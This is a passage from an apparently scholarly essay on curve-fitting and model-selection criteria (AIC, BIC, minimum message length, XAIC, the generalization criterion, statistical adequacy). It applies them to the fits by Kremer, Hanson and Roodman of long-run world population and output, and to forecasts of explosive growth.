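A theory can still get some support from data that helped shape it. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that fitting a theory to known facts is a poor method only when it does nothing to prevent overfitting. Fatollahi and Alishahi likewise say that such data do support the theory, but more weakly.

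The superexponential law is a borderline case. Von Foerster's group had already applied it to world population, which dominates the ancient GWP record, so the law became a candidate partly because of much the same data. Any independent reason for considering it must come from theories of why growth would speed up with size.

### Kukla's objection

In 1995 the philosopher André Kukla raised a related difficulty. By Akaike's criterion, the best curve need not be the closest to the data, but every data set still has infinitely many equally good candidates, including curves with as many bumps as one likes.

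The child's heights show how easy it is to make them. Take the family

height = a + b × age + 50 × sin(π × age)

The sine term is zero on every birthday, so this family fits the eleven measurements exactly as well as the straight lines do. The number 50 is fixed, so the family still has only two adjustable parameters and its AIC score is the same. But the child's height on this curve is 50 cm above the straight line at two and a half, and 50 cm below it at three and a half. Replacing 50 with any other number gives another family with the same score.

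Akaike's theorem still holds for these families. If the new measurements also fall on birthdays, the wavy curves will predict them just as well as the straight line. The score contains no information about the ages in between. To reject the wavy curves, one has to know something else about children, such as that they do not shrink by a metre in a year. Fatollahi and Alishahi's rule also rejects them, because nobody has an independent reason to consider them. That seems right, but it means that much of the choice between curves is made before anyone calculates a score. Goodman's riddle, which uses the invented colour "grue", raises a similar problem about the terms people use to describe the data.

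### Bayesian alternatives

Bayesians instead start with a *prior probability* for each hypothesis, which is its plausibility before the data, and use Bayes's theorem to turn it into a *posterior probability* once the data are in. They measure the fit of a family by the average likelihood of its members, weighted by their priors. A very flexible family contains many curves that fit badly, so its average can be low even if its best member fits well.

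Calculating that average exactly is often difficult. In 1978 the statistician Gideon Schwarz published an approximation, now called the *Bayesian information criterion* or BIC. Sober sets the two formulas side by side:

AIC: log-likelihood of the best member − k

BIC: log-likelihood of the best member − k × log(n)/2

Here n is the number of data points, written N in Akaike's formula above. On the scale of the worked example, each parameter adds 2 to the AIC score and log(n) to the BIC score, so BIC penalizes parameters more heavily when there are eight or more data points. With 22 data points, log(n) is about 3.09. If the parabola has a sum of squares of 17, its BIC score is 26.27 against 26.18 for the line, so BIC narrowly selects the line where AIC selects the parabola. AIC estimates which family will predict best, while BIC indicates which is most probable if the families have equal priors.

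Forster and Sober object that probability cannot explain why anyone prefers a simpler family of curves. Every straight line is also a parabola, so it is always at least as probable that the true curve is a parabola as that it is a straight line. Similarly, the growth law with B left free includes exponential growth as the case B = 0. A Bayesian can compare the straight lines with only those parabolas that curve. Forster and Sober reply that this changes the question, since scientists were choosing between the original families.

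The sub-family problem is easier for Bayesians. A single curve from a continuous family normally has a prior probability of zero, and a good fit cannot raise it. A curve has a prior above zero only if somebody already had a reason to take it seriously. Fatollahi and Alishahi see this as the Bayesian form of their own rule.

A Bayesian can give simpler families of curves higher priors, but then has to explain why simpler families are more likely to be true, which was the original puzzle. Priors may also be unable to express every preference for simplicity. Belot proves in *Curve-Fitting for Bayesians?* that there are simplicity-driven methods of curve fitting that no orthodox Bayesian prior can reproduce.

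Dowe and colleagues defend *minimum message length*, a Bayesian method developed largely by Chris Wallace. It selects the hypothesis that allows the data to be sent in the shortest two-part coded message. The first part states the hypothesis, and the second gives the data in a code that is efficient if the hypothesis is true. A more complex curve lengthens the first part but may shorten the second by leaving less to explain.

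The method also determines how precisely to state a parameter, because extra digits lengthen the message. For example, with 100 trials and an unknown chance of success, where every chance is equally plausible beforehand, only ten estimates are worth stating. Anything from 33 to 49 successes leads to the same estimate, 0.41. Dowe and colleagues use this to answer another of Forster's arguments, that scientists cannot be aiming at probable truth because no exact curve is ever true. They say scientists can aim for a curve that is true to the precision the data allow.

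They also have an answer about nested families. If the message has to name a family before giving the curve, a parabola takes longer to state than a line, and it is worth stating only if it shortens the rest of the message by more than the extra length. Their method can therefore favor a simpler family even though the larger family that contains it is more probable, because it does not look for the most probable family.

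Dowe and colleagues report that minimum message length outperformed AIC in every direct comparison. However, they advocate the method, and some of their examples, like the random gap, lie outside the assumptions of Akaike's theorem. They argue more convincingly that a method that predicts well can be poor at finding the true process, and vice versa.

Using message lengths still requires priors. Sober objects to a similar measure, minimum description length, because the length of a statement depends on the language used to write it. Dowe and colleagues agree that choosing a code amounts to choosing priors. A hypothesis that takes ten binary digits to state has, in effect, a prior of 1 in 1,024. Defending the code therefore means defending the priors, which requires more than the data.

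The dispute over penalties may matter little for the choice between exponential and superexponential growth. Superexponential growth adds one parameter, the scale effect B. With 36 data points, B has to improve the fit by more than 2 on the scale of the worked example to give a better AIC score, and by more than 3.6 to give a better BIC score. An improvement between those figures would be weak evidence for acceleration under either criterion, and a large improvement would favor acceleration under both. But some accelerating laws, such as a version of Ord's y·log y law with an adjustable scale, have no explosion year and as many parameters as the superexponential law. Each criterion gives families with the same number of parameters the same penalty, so their scores differ only in how well they fit the past.

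## Growth curves fitted to the record, and how well they fit

Growth was so slow in ancient times compared with today that almost any accelerating curve will fit the record better than a single exponential. A harder test is to compare steady acceleration with a few separate jumps in the growth rate, such as at the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution, with roughly constant growth in between. Michael Kremer, Robin Hanson and David Roodman each fitted a curve to the long-run record, but they used different data and different assumptions about error, so their results are hard to compare.

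### Kremer's regression on population

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, began with a theory in which a larger population produces more ideas for everyone, because any number of people can use an idea without using it up. If technology also limits how many people the world can support, the population's growth rate should be proportional to its size, which means B = 1 in the growth law.

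To test this, Kremer took a population series going back a million years and calculated the average annual growth rate between each pair of neighbouring dates. The regression then looked for the values of s, B and δ that best predicted each growth rate from the population at the start of the interval:

growth rate = s × population^B + δ + error

With data up to 1960, the estimate of B was 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112. The *standard error* is the typical size of the error that chance alone would cause in an estimate. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate, which here means between about 1.0 and 1.44. Another version of the regression gave 1.03, so both results are close to what the theory predicted.

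Roodman objects to how Kremer's regression treats random error. The regression adds a separate error to each interval's growth, and that error affects later intervals only by changing their starting population. But if larger populations grow faster, a lucky decade raises growth in the years that follow, so luck compounds within intervals as well as between them. If the regression's rule holds for five-year intervals, a different rule must therefore hold for ten-year intervals, but Kremer uses the same rule for both.

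Roodman checked how much this flaw matters by simulating histories in which the true B was 0.552. Kremer's method was off by only 0.02 on average, but its estimates were nearly three times as scattered as those from Roodman's method. The flaw therefore seems to reduce precision without causing much bias. For population since 10,000 BCE, Roodman's method gave a B of 0.56, about half of Kremer's figure. Much of that gap probably arises because Roodman's data include the decades after 1960, when population growth slowed sharply.

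### Hanson's sum of exponentials

Hanson fitted a model to 54 values of world output, mostly De Long's, reaching back to 2 million BCE. The model treats the world economy as the sum of several smaller economies, each growing at its own constant rate, so the total's growth rate rises even though each part's stays the same. Suppose one economy of size 100 grows by 1% a year and another of size 1 grows by 5%. Total growth is close to 1% at first. After about 119 years the two are the same size, and from then on total growth approaches 5%.

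Four exponentials fit the record well. The slowest, which Hanson identifies with hunting, doubled every 230,000 years. Farming doubled every 860 years and became the largest of the four around 4700 BCE. A mode that doubled every 58 years became the largest in 1730, and industry, which doubled every 15 years, replaced it in 1903. Hanson could not find a natural interpretation for the 58-year mode, which seemed only to make the change from farming to industry gradual enough.

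A second version dropped that mode and combined the other three using a formula that lets each transition be sudden or gradual:

combined output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the sizes of the old and new modes. When a is 1, the two sizes add up. A large a gives a sharp switch between the modes, and an a close to 0 gives a very slow one. The fitted value of a was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson preferred this version, which has as many parameters as the first and slightly smaller errors.

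Hanson reports average errors of 1.8% and 1.7% for the two versions, against 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which becomes infinite in 2004. If the 54 errors were independent, this difference would give Hanson's curves a log-likelihood advantage of more than 40 units, far more than the penalty for a few extra parameters. But the errors are not independent, because the largest come from swings that last roughly 500 to 1,500 years, so neighbouring points tend to fall on the same side of the curve. The comparison still favours Hanson's curves, but much less strongly than it would if the errors were independent.

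### Roodman's random process

Roodman wrote the paper in 2020 and posted it to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. It builds chance into growth itself: at every moment output follows a trend and also receives a small random shock, and both affect all later growth. Informally, the model is

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

where Y is GWP. It has four adjustable parameters:

- s measures how strongly existing output feeds further growth, through investment in people, equipment and ideas.
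- B is the scale effect, as in the law without shocks.
- δ is a constant rate of decay or improvement that does not depend on the size of the economy.
- σ sets the size of the random shocks.

The typical shock to the growth rate also rises with output, in proportion to Y^(B/2). Roodman chose this rule because it makes the equations solvable, and warns that it may give a wrong estimate of how random economic history has been.

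For any starting output, the model gives a probability distribution for output at any later date. Roodman chose values for the four parameters that made the recorded outputs most probable, predicting each output from the one before. This method can handle the uneven gaps in the record, which are 5,000 years at one end and nine at the other.

The preferred fit, with its B of 0.55 and median explosion year of 2047, uses one value per decade after 1950, plus 2019. It is the last row below, after Roodman's fits to three other samples:

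| First year | Data after 1950 | B (standard error) | Median explosion year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Annual | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) |
| 1 million BCE | Every ten years | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) |
| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) |

B is far above zero in all four samples, but the explosion year is less stable. Choosing a different sample can move it by 32 years, and one estimate, 2073, lies outside the preferred fit's 95% range of 2031 to 2063. The standard error measures uncertainty within one sample and one model, so it leaves out uncertainty about which sample to use.

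Roodman avoided annual figures because they contain recessions and recoveries, which could cause a model with no memory of earlier years to underestimate growth's tendency to accelerate. He started in 10,000 BCE because language probably changed how technology spread, so one set of parameters may not describe the periods before and after language emerged.

The full series supports that suspicion. When the model is fitted to all the data, it implies a 98% chance that an economy starting at the level of 1 million BCE would never explode. The preferred fit, which leaves out the earlier data, implies that an economy starting at the level of 10,000 BCE is almost certain to explode eventually. Leaving out that data is sensible, but it also allows for one break in history without counting it as a parameter.

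To test for acceleration, Roodman compared the preferred fit with a version that sets s to zero, which leaves exponential growth with random shocks. The accelerating version raises the log-likelihood by about 31 units, making the data roughly 25 trillion times as probable. Under the Akaike criterion, a gain of only one unit is enough to justify its one extra parameter. This is overwhelming evidence against a constant growth rate over twelve thousand years, but not against a history with jumps, which Roodman did not test.

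### Do the observations fall where the model predicts?

In Roodman's graph of 10,000 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles. This is a weak test because the simulated histories differ enormously, and it is especially weak for a model fitted to the same data. In a smaller set of twenty that Roodman also plotted, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others have not done so by 5000 CE.

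A better test is to use the model to predict a distribution for each observation from the one before it. If the model is right, about a tenth of the observations should fall below the 10th percentile of their predicted distributions, another tenth between the 10th and the 20th, and so on. One observation's percentile also should not help predict the next one's.

The preferred fit passes the test for even spread (p = 0.49), though Roodman notes that the test may have missed a problem because there are so few observations. It fails the test for independence (p = 0.007), which means a pattern this strong would appear less than 1% of the time if the model were right. The percentiles rise steadily across 1820, 1870 and 1913, and from 1960 on each one is lower than the last. Both fits that use annual data fail both tests.

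The table below uses Roodman's published parameters to explain the pattern. It compares the growth implied by the fitted trend with the growth in his data, starting each period from recorded output and leaving out the random shocks.

| Period | Growth implied by the trend (% a year) | Recorded growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
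| 1913–1950 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 1950–1970 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| 1970–1990 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1990–2010 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| 2010–2019 | 7.4 | 3.6 |

Growth was above the trend for 150 years and then stopped rising, while the trend kept rising. By the last period, the trend was twice the recorded rate. The forecast of 2047 assumes that growth is already about 7% a year. If we keep B at 0.55 but start from the recorded rate of 3.6%, the explosion moves to about 2070.

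The model allows such large misses because its shocks are large. At 2019's level of output, the fitted parameters imply a typical shock of about 10 percentage points to a single year's growth, although recorded annual growth has stayed between about −1% and 7% since 1950. One decade of growth at half the trend rate is therefore unsurprising under the model, and only the long series of such decades indicates a problem with the fit.

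These tests still use parameters fitted to the whole record, including the values they predict. Roodman therefore ran another version that predicts each value using only data from earlier dates. To predict 1820, for example, this version fits the model to the record up to 1700 and simulates many paths from 1700 to 1820. The same procedure gave predictions for 14 dates from 1600 to 2019. Most earlier dates had too little data before them to fit the model reliably.

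Roodman reports that recorded output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's prediction. The percentiles for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though by then the fits included some of the nineteenth century's fast growth. If the model were right, three percentiles in a row above the 90th would occur anywhere among 14 dates only about 1% of the time. The four percentiles since 1990 were all low. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record suggests.

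Either a single jump to a new, constant growth rate or a smooth law with shocks that last for generations would produce this pattern. A burst of invention or a long peace, for example, can raise growth for many decades. If the shocks last that long, B could still be above zero, but the standard errors would be too small and the distribution of explosion years would be unreliable.

### Smooth acceleration or separate jumps

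In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined the claim that, from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century, the economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size. Growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. He judged that a one-off transition fit the evidence at least as well.

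Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Archaeological data, such as population estimates from radiocarbon dates, if anything counted slightly against steady acceleration, though Garfinkel doubted how informative they were. Garfinkel also fitted the growth law to population figures up to 1700 and got a range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes both zero, which means exponential growth, and values close to Roodman's 0.55, so the pre-industrial data are too weak to rule out either.

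In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the view that growth had accelerated. Output grew about fivefold between 1 CE and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the ten thousand years before 1 CE. In Roodman's data it grew only about 50-fold, so growth must have been slower before 1 CE than after it.

That is right for the whole period, but most of the difference comes from its two ends. In Roodman's data, output grew by an average of 0.07% a year from 5000 BCE to 1 CE and 0.08% from 1 CE to 1500, while population growth slowed slightly, from 0.070% to 0.064%. The growth rate on his fitted trend rises from 0.02% a year in 5000 BCE to 0.16% in 1 CE and 0.32% in 1500. On average, this part of the record looks more like the constant growth of Hanson's farming mode than like smooth acceleration.

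The comparison depends heavily on the figure for 1 CE, which could easily be wrong. If only half as many people were alive then, population growth would have roughly doubled after 1 CE, which would fit the accelerating account. Christiano accepted that errors of this size were plausible and that, without these figures, there is little evidence either way about acceleration between 10,000 BCE and 1500.

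Roodman's main reply was that Garfinkel's post tested whether B equals 1, when any B above zero leads to an explosion. This fairly answers the post's objections to strict proportionality, but not the case for jumps, because a step up in growth rates also produces a positive B when someone fits a smooth law across it. A B above zero in Roodman's full record shows that growth was faster when the economy was larger, but not whether it sped up gradually or all at once.

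Roodman accepted much of this. Roodman used the random process partly to test whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions could be ordinary noise around a smooth trend, and the percentile tests suggested they could not. Roodman agreed that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, but knew of no simple theory that would produce them.

Christiano was more sceptical of jumps. A model with three exponentials has many more parameters, and Christiano thought it fitted the data badly after 1500, when they are most reliable. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like one exponential taking over from another. The spread of potatoes and maize from the Americas may also have given population growth a one-time boost in that period.

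They also disagreed about causes. Garfinkel listed many differences between farming and industrial economies, including their energy sources, education, institutions and organised research. Christiano pointed out that a long list makes a sudden jump less likely unless all the items changed together. Garfinkel thought they did change within a few centuries, and that historians often describe one change as leading to another, but found none of those accounts fully satisfying.

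Neither Hanson's curves nor Roodman's fit recent growth well. In Hanson's preferred version, industry has a doubling time of 6.3 years and matches the older farming mode in size in 2020. Total growth in that year is the average of the two modes' rates, about 5.7%, well above the recorded 3.6%. The version with four simple exponentials is closer, at 4.7%. A jump to roughly constant growth of 3 to 4% best matches the decades since 1970, but neither Hanson nor Roodman fitted such a curve.

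### What extra parameters must achieve

The Akaike criterion subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each parameter, so it favors a model with m extra parameters only if that model makes the data more than e^m times as probable. Suppose someone divides Roodman's full record into foraging, farming and industrial eras, using dates from history books, and fits all four parameters separately in each. The model then has twelve parameters instead of four, so it must make the data more than e^8 ≈ 2,980 times as probable as the four-parameter model does.

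With the two dates fixed in advance, the required factor of 2,980 means that the probability of each observation needs to rise by only about 23% on average, because the full record, with one value per decade after 1950, has 38 observations. If the analyst also chooses the dates to improve the fit, there are ten extra parameters and the factor rises to about 22,000. Having so few data raises the requirement further. As a rough guide, the small-sample correction for ordinary regression raises the factor for fixed dates from 2,980 to about 800,000. The foraging era would also have only three intervals from which to estimate four parameters.

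A model of jumps with fewer parameters would incur a much smaller penalty. Its six parameters could be a constant growth rate for each of three eras, the two dates when the rate changes, and the size of the shocks. That is two more than Roodman's model has, and to justify the extra two, the model would need to make the data only about seven times as probable as Roodman's does. The objection that jumps use too many parameters therefore has little force until someone specifies the model.

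The published fits have these parameters:

| Fit | Parameters | What it predicts | How error enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer | 4: s, B, δ and the size of the errors | Population growth in each interval | A separate error in each growth rate |
| Hanson | 9: eight for the curve, one for the size of the errors | The logarithm of output at each date | A separate error at each date |
| Roodman | 4: s, B, δ and σ | Output at each date, given the previous value | Shocks that affect later growth |

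Hanson's fit and Roodman's cannot be compared by their AIC scores, because such scores are comparable only when the models predict the same data. Hanson used 54 values going back two million years, while Roodman's preferred series has 36 and starts in 10,000 BCE. If both were fitted to the same data, Hanson's fit would have to make the data e^5, or about 148, times as probable to match Roodman's AIC score, because it has five more parameters. Comparing likelihoods from the two papers would not show whether it does, even if both papers reported them.

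The likelihood of continuous data is a probability density, so its size also depends on the units. If the parent records the child's eleven heights in metres instead of centimetres, the density at each point under the fitted straight line becomes 100 times larger, and the likelihood of all eleven rises by a factor of 10^22. This adds about 51 units of log-likelihood without improving the fit. Switching from output to its logarithm also changes the density, by a different factor for each observation.

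Even with the same data and units, a model's likelihood depends on its assumptions about error. Suppose a plague cuts output by a third, and output stays below the old trend for three centuries. Hanson's method compares output with a fixed curve, so it counts a new miss at every date in those centuries. Roodman's method counts the initial fall as one large shock and then predicts growth from the new, lower level. A difference in likelihood between the two could therefore come from how they treat the plague, in which case it would not be evidence about whether growth accelerates smoothly or in jumps.

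In the exchange with Garfinkel, Roodman also argued that when fit is judged by eye, any curve fits the record if the analyst can call every miss an error without saying how errors behave. Roodman's example was the Manhattan skyline.

A fair comparison would fit a smooth trend and a trend with jumps to the same data, assuming the same kind of random shocks in both. Christiano guessed that smooth acceleration would fit Chinese population data better, while Roodman was interested in building a random process with jumps. A test on world data would depend mostly on the Industrial Revolution, because Roodman's preferred series has only two values before 4000 BCE for dating the change to farming.

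## Why a good fit inside the record does not guarantee a forecast beyond it

If smooth acceleration beat every model with jumps in the fair comparison, it would be the best available summary of growth up to 2019. Forster and Sober's argument would give a reason to trust the model's predictions only if the new observations came from the same process as the old ones and the true curve stayed the same.

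Both conditions are doubtful for a forecast of explosive growth. In Roodman's law the growth rate depends on the level of output, and there are no observations of how an economy far larger than today's grows. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the fit gives a 50% chance that growth reaches 30% a year by 2043. On the fitted trend, growth reaches that rate when output is more than ten times its 2019 level, so observations from that time would not come from the same conditions as the record. If a regime change is also coming, the true curve will change too.

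### A bend too slight to notice

A forecast can go badly wrong even when the true curve never changes. In an invented example, someone measures a quantity at x = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, with errors of variance 1. The true curve is a straight line plus a slight bend, 0.02x². At the eleven points, the closest straight line is never more than 0.3 from the true curve, well below the typical measurement error.

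The bend adds 0.34 to the line's expected sum of squares. A parabola would remove that 0.34 and another 1 by fitting noise. This average reduction of 1.34 is less than AIC's penalty of 2 for an extra parameter, so AIC selects the line in about 77% of samples. The fitted line is the right choice for predicting new measurements at the same eleven points, where its expected sum of squares is 13.34, compared with 14 for the parabola.

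Now use both curves to predict the value at x = 30. The eleven points centre on 5, and their squared distances from 5 add up to 110, which gives the variance of each fitted curve at any x:

line: 1/11 + (x − 5)²/110

parabola: the same, plus ((x − 5)² − 10)²/858

No straight line can match the (x − 5)² − 10 part of x², so on average the fitted line differs from the true curve by 0.02 times that expression. The table gives this difference and the standard error calculated under each family, with cubics added for comparison.

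| x | Line's average miss | Standard error, line | Standard error, parabola | Standard error, cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 15 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 10.9 |
| 30 | 12.3 | 2.4 | 21 | 194 |

At x = 30, the line misses the true value by about 12, although its calculated standard error is 2.4. Its 95% interval contains the true value in fewer than one in a thousand samples. The parabola's interval is wide enough to contain the true value in about 95% of samples.

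The parabola is still the worse forecast. Its typical error at x = 30 is 21, compared with 12.5 for the line, counting both the miss and the noise. The problem with the line is its stated uncertainty, which allows for error in the slope and height but treats the straight shape as certain. The parabola has the same problem because it treats the absence of a cubic term as certain, and a cubic's standard error would be nine times larger. The choice of family hardly matters inside the range of the data, but far outside it, the reported uncertainty depends mostly on that choice.

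Roodman's standard error of eight years for the explosion year has the same limitation, because its calculation assumes the power law. Adding a parameter that lets the scale effect fade as output grows would give a larger family of curves. The best-fitting curve in that family would fit the 36 values at least as well as the power law does, and it might have no explosion year.

### Testing a model on new conditions

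Such forecasts combine two kinds of error. *Estimation error* arises because noise pushes the fitted parameters away from the best values in the family, and it shrinks as data accumulate. *Extrapolation error* arises because even the best curve in the family may differ from the truth outside the range of the data. AIC's penalty for parameters corrects for estimation error. A family's wrong form affects the score only to the extent that it worsens the fit inside that range.

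Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, tested extrapolation on data without noise. They imagined shoppers whose probability of buying a product rises along an S-shaped curve as the product's usefulness goes from 0 to 5. They fitted three families of curves to the exact probabilities for usefulness up to 3.5, then used the fitted curves to predict the probabilities above 3.5.

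A cubic polynomial fitted best, with a log-likelihood only 0.21 below that of the true curve. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped but not quite correct, was 1.61 below, and a straight line was 15.85 below. Above 3.5, the cubic's shortfall grew to 9.56, while the logistic's grew only to 3.64. The cubic had turned downward, implying that shoppers would buy the most useful products less often than somewhat less useful ones, and the straight line gave probabilities above 1. More data from the lower range could not have helped, because the fits already used the exact probabilities.

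Busemeyer and Wang's *generalization criterion* tests models on conditions they were not fitted to. Researchers divide the experimental conditions into two sets and fit all the models to the first set. They check that the parameter estimates are precise and that the models make different predictions for the second set. Then they compare those predictions with the results, without refitting. A flexible model has no built-in advantage in this test, so the criterion does not penalize extra parameters. *Cross-validation*, which is better known, also holds back some data, but from the same conditions, and in large samples it tends to agree with AIC.

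In their other example, Busemeyer and Wang simulated people choosing between gambles. They fitted three models to 17 gambles with small and medium payoffs and tested them on 12 with large payoffs. Both scores below are relative to the true model, and lower is better.

| Model | Parameters | AIC, small and medium payoffs | Prediction error, large payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversimplified | 1 | 840.8 | 6,420 |
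| Overly complex | 6 | 44.8 | 74,216 |
| Principled | 2 | 176.8 | 272 |

AIC preferred the six-parameter model, which then extrapolated far worse than the others. The principled model was false, because it assumed that people value each extra dollar equally, and the simulated people did not. But it was the only model that included the fact that people choose less consistently when the outcomes of the gambles vary widely. Busemeyer and Wang had generated the choices from a theory that contains this effect, so the example shows that a model built on a correct principle can extrapolate well, but not how to find out which principles are correct.

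For economic growth, the obvious version of this test would fit each model to the small economies of the past and predict the large ones that followed. Roodman came close to this by predicting each value from earlier data. The predictions were poor, too low for the nineteenth century and too high for recent decades. A stricter version would fit the models only to data from before 1700, but Garfinkel's fit to population in that period left B too uncertain for the criterion to work.

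The criterion also assumes that the parameters keep the same values in both sets of conditions, so it cannot rule out a regime change after the last observation. A model that predicted the industrial economy from data on farming economies would deserve some trust when it forecasts large changes, but it would still be untested on economies ten times the size of today's, because no data on such economies exist.

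### A charge that grows with distance

Another approach is to change the penalty. van Ommen (2015), in *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified*, a Leiden dissertation, points out that AIC estimates how well a curve will predict new outputs at the old inputs. For the child's heights, that means fresh measurements on the same birthdays. The proposed replacement, *extra-sample AIC* or XAIC, is

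−2 × log-likelihood of the best member + k + κ

where κ (kappa) measures how far the new inputs lie from the old ones, given the family's formula. For lines and polynomials with a known error variance of 1, κ at a single new point is the number of observations times the squared standard error there. Its average over the old inputs is k, so for those inputs the penalty goes back to AIC's 2k.

In the line-and-parabola example, κ at x = 30 is 63.5 for the line and about 4,912 for the parabola. XAIC therefore selects the parabola only if it lowers the sum of squares by about 4,850, whereas AIC requires a reduction of only 2. As a result, XAIC almost always selects the line, which has the smaller typical error at that point.

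van Ommen tested the method on 100 noisy points from the V-shaped function |x|, using polynomials of degree 0 to 6. Most of the points lay near zero. AIC, with its small-sample correction, chose a degree of 5.4 on average. When XAIC was set for new inputs spread twice as widely as the old ones, it chose a parabola in all 100 runs and made smaller errors far from the centre. A version that chooses a separate model for each new point averaged degree 5.6 at x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 4, where there were hardly any data.

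XAIC corrects for estimation error that grows with distance. Its derivation assumes that the family contains the true distribution and that the noise is the same at the new inputs, so it has no term for the error from a family with the wrong form. Suppose the bend in the example were x² instead of 0.02x². The line would miss some of the eleven points by 15 units, and a plot would clearly show a curve. The parabola would lower the sum of squares by about 859, far less than the 4,850 XAIC requires at x = 30. XAIC would therefore choose the line, which would miss by 615 there. With six measurements at each point instead of one, XAIC would usually choose the parabola.

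A forecast for an economy ten times today's size would increase the penalty for including the scale effect in the same way. Roodman's gain of 31 units of log-likelihood easily exceeds AIC's penalty, but it might not exceed XAIC's for a forecast that far beyond the record. If XAIC then selected constant growth, it would be because the record leaves B too uncertain for such a distant prediction, and the selection would not be evidence that growth will stay constant.

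### Whether any of the candidates is good enough

AIC, XAIC and the generalization criterion all rank models already proposed. The econometrician Aris Spanos objects that the best of a bad set of models may still be useless. Spanos (2006), in *The Curve-Fitting Problem, Akaike-type Model Selection, and the Error Statistical Approach*, argues that a model must first be *statistically adequate*, meaning that its assumptions about probability hold for the data and its errors show no pattern. AIC uses a likelihood calculated on those assumptions. Kepler's ellipse is statistically adequate for 28 of Kepler's own observations of Mars. Ptolemy's model of planetary motion is inadequate because its errors are strongly patterned, according to Spanos (2010), in *Akaike-type criteria and the reliability of inference*.

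The main example comes from *Methodology in Practice* (Mayo and Spanos 2004). An economist tries to explain the population of the United States from 1955 to 1989 using a secret variable, which is the number of pairs of shoes owned by Spanos's grandmother. A straight line fits the 35 annual values with an R² of 0.995, and its slope is 79 standard errors from zero. Spanos then used AIC to choose among polynomials in this variable from degree one to degree five, and both AIC and BIC selected degree four.

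If the straight line's errors were random, their ups and downs should form about 23 unbroken runs. They formed only 18 (p ≈ 0.02), which suggests that the errors were not random. Population and shoes both rose over time, which is enough to produce a close fit between them. When Mayo and Spanos added a time trend and the values from the previous two years, the shoes no longer helped to predict population (p = 0.82).

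This larger model would have ranked above the fourth-degree polynomial if it had been on the list, because its AIC score is −101.7, against 33.8 for the polynomial, and lower scores are better. The problem was the list of candidates, since ranking models by AIC compares them only with each other and cannot show that all of them are poor.

When econometricians find that each year's error resembles the last one, they often add a parameter for the resemblance. Here that would have hidden the problem. Adding the parameter raises R² to 0.996, and the new errors pass the independence test that the old ones failed, yet the shoes still look like an excellent predictor. As Mayo and Spanos stress, failing that test shows that something is wrong with the model, but not what.

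Growth curves can fit about as closely as the shoes did. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports an R² of 0.9956 for a simple hyperbolic curve fitted to world output from year 1 to 1973. The hyperbolic law has much more support than the shoes, since there are theories of why growth should depend on size. But the high R² adds little to that support, because almost any two steadily rising series will produce one.

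The errors are more informative than the overall fit. Roodman's fit failed the test for independent errors, and population also departs systematically from the hyperbolic law. *Models of the World human population growth* (2009) finds that the growth rate rose linearly with population until there were about three billion people, peaked at 2.1% a year, and then fell. If the growth rate had stayed proportional to population, it would be about 5.6% a year at eight billion people, rather than the actual rate of about 1%.

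Spanos expects an inadequate curve to keep predicting too high or too low. The recent errors suggest that the growth curves will predict too high, but they do not show which model should replace those curves. Allowing Roodman's shocks to last for generations might make the errors look random, as the extra parameter did for the shoes, but the model could still have the wrong law.

Passing these tests would not make a distant forecast reliable either. In the line-and-parabola example, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the bend in only 9% of samples, so the line would usually pass and still miss by 12 at x = 30. Spanos also makes an exception for cases where the underlying process changes, as when a child stops growing.

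### False models that predict well

A good reply to Spanos is that a model does not have to be true to predict well. Van Ommen notes that AIC can still work well with false models, although the derivation of its penalty assumes a true one. Badly wrong models fit worse, and enough data rules them out. The straight line in the example was false, yet it had a smaller typical error than the parabola even at x = 30. In Busemeyer and Wang's gambles, the model that predicted best for large payoffs misdescribed how people value money.

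A model with patterned errors can still be useful for forecasting if the part it gets wrong doesn't matter to the forecast. Roodman's fit could be badly wrong about the Black Death, or about incomes in 1000 CE, and still be right about the coming decades.

The errors since 1960 are harder to excuse, because the forecast of an explosion depends on growth speeding up as output rises, and since 1970 it has not. These fifty years of data fit two explanations equally well. Growth may have stopped depending on the size of output in the twentieth century, or it may have had a long run of bad luck and will return to the trend. The high growth before 1913 shows that such long departures from the trend can happen.

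## Goodman's riddle and the choice of what to extrapolate

When two hypotheses agree about every observation so far but disagree about the next one, we can't choose between them by how well they fit the data. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented colour word to show how easy it is to construct such pairs. The same construction works for curves. When we study economic growth, it raises the question of which quantity to describe before we choose a curve.

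### Green and grue

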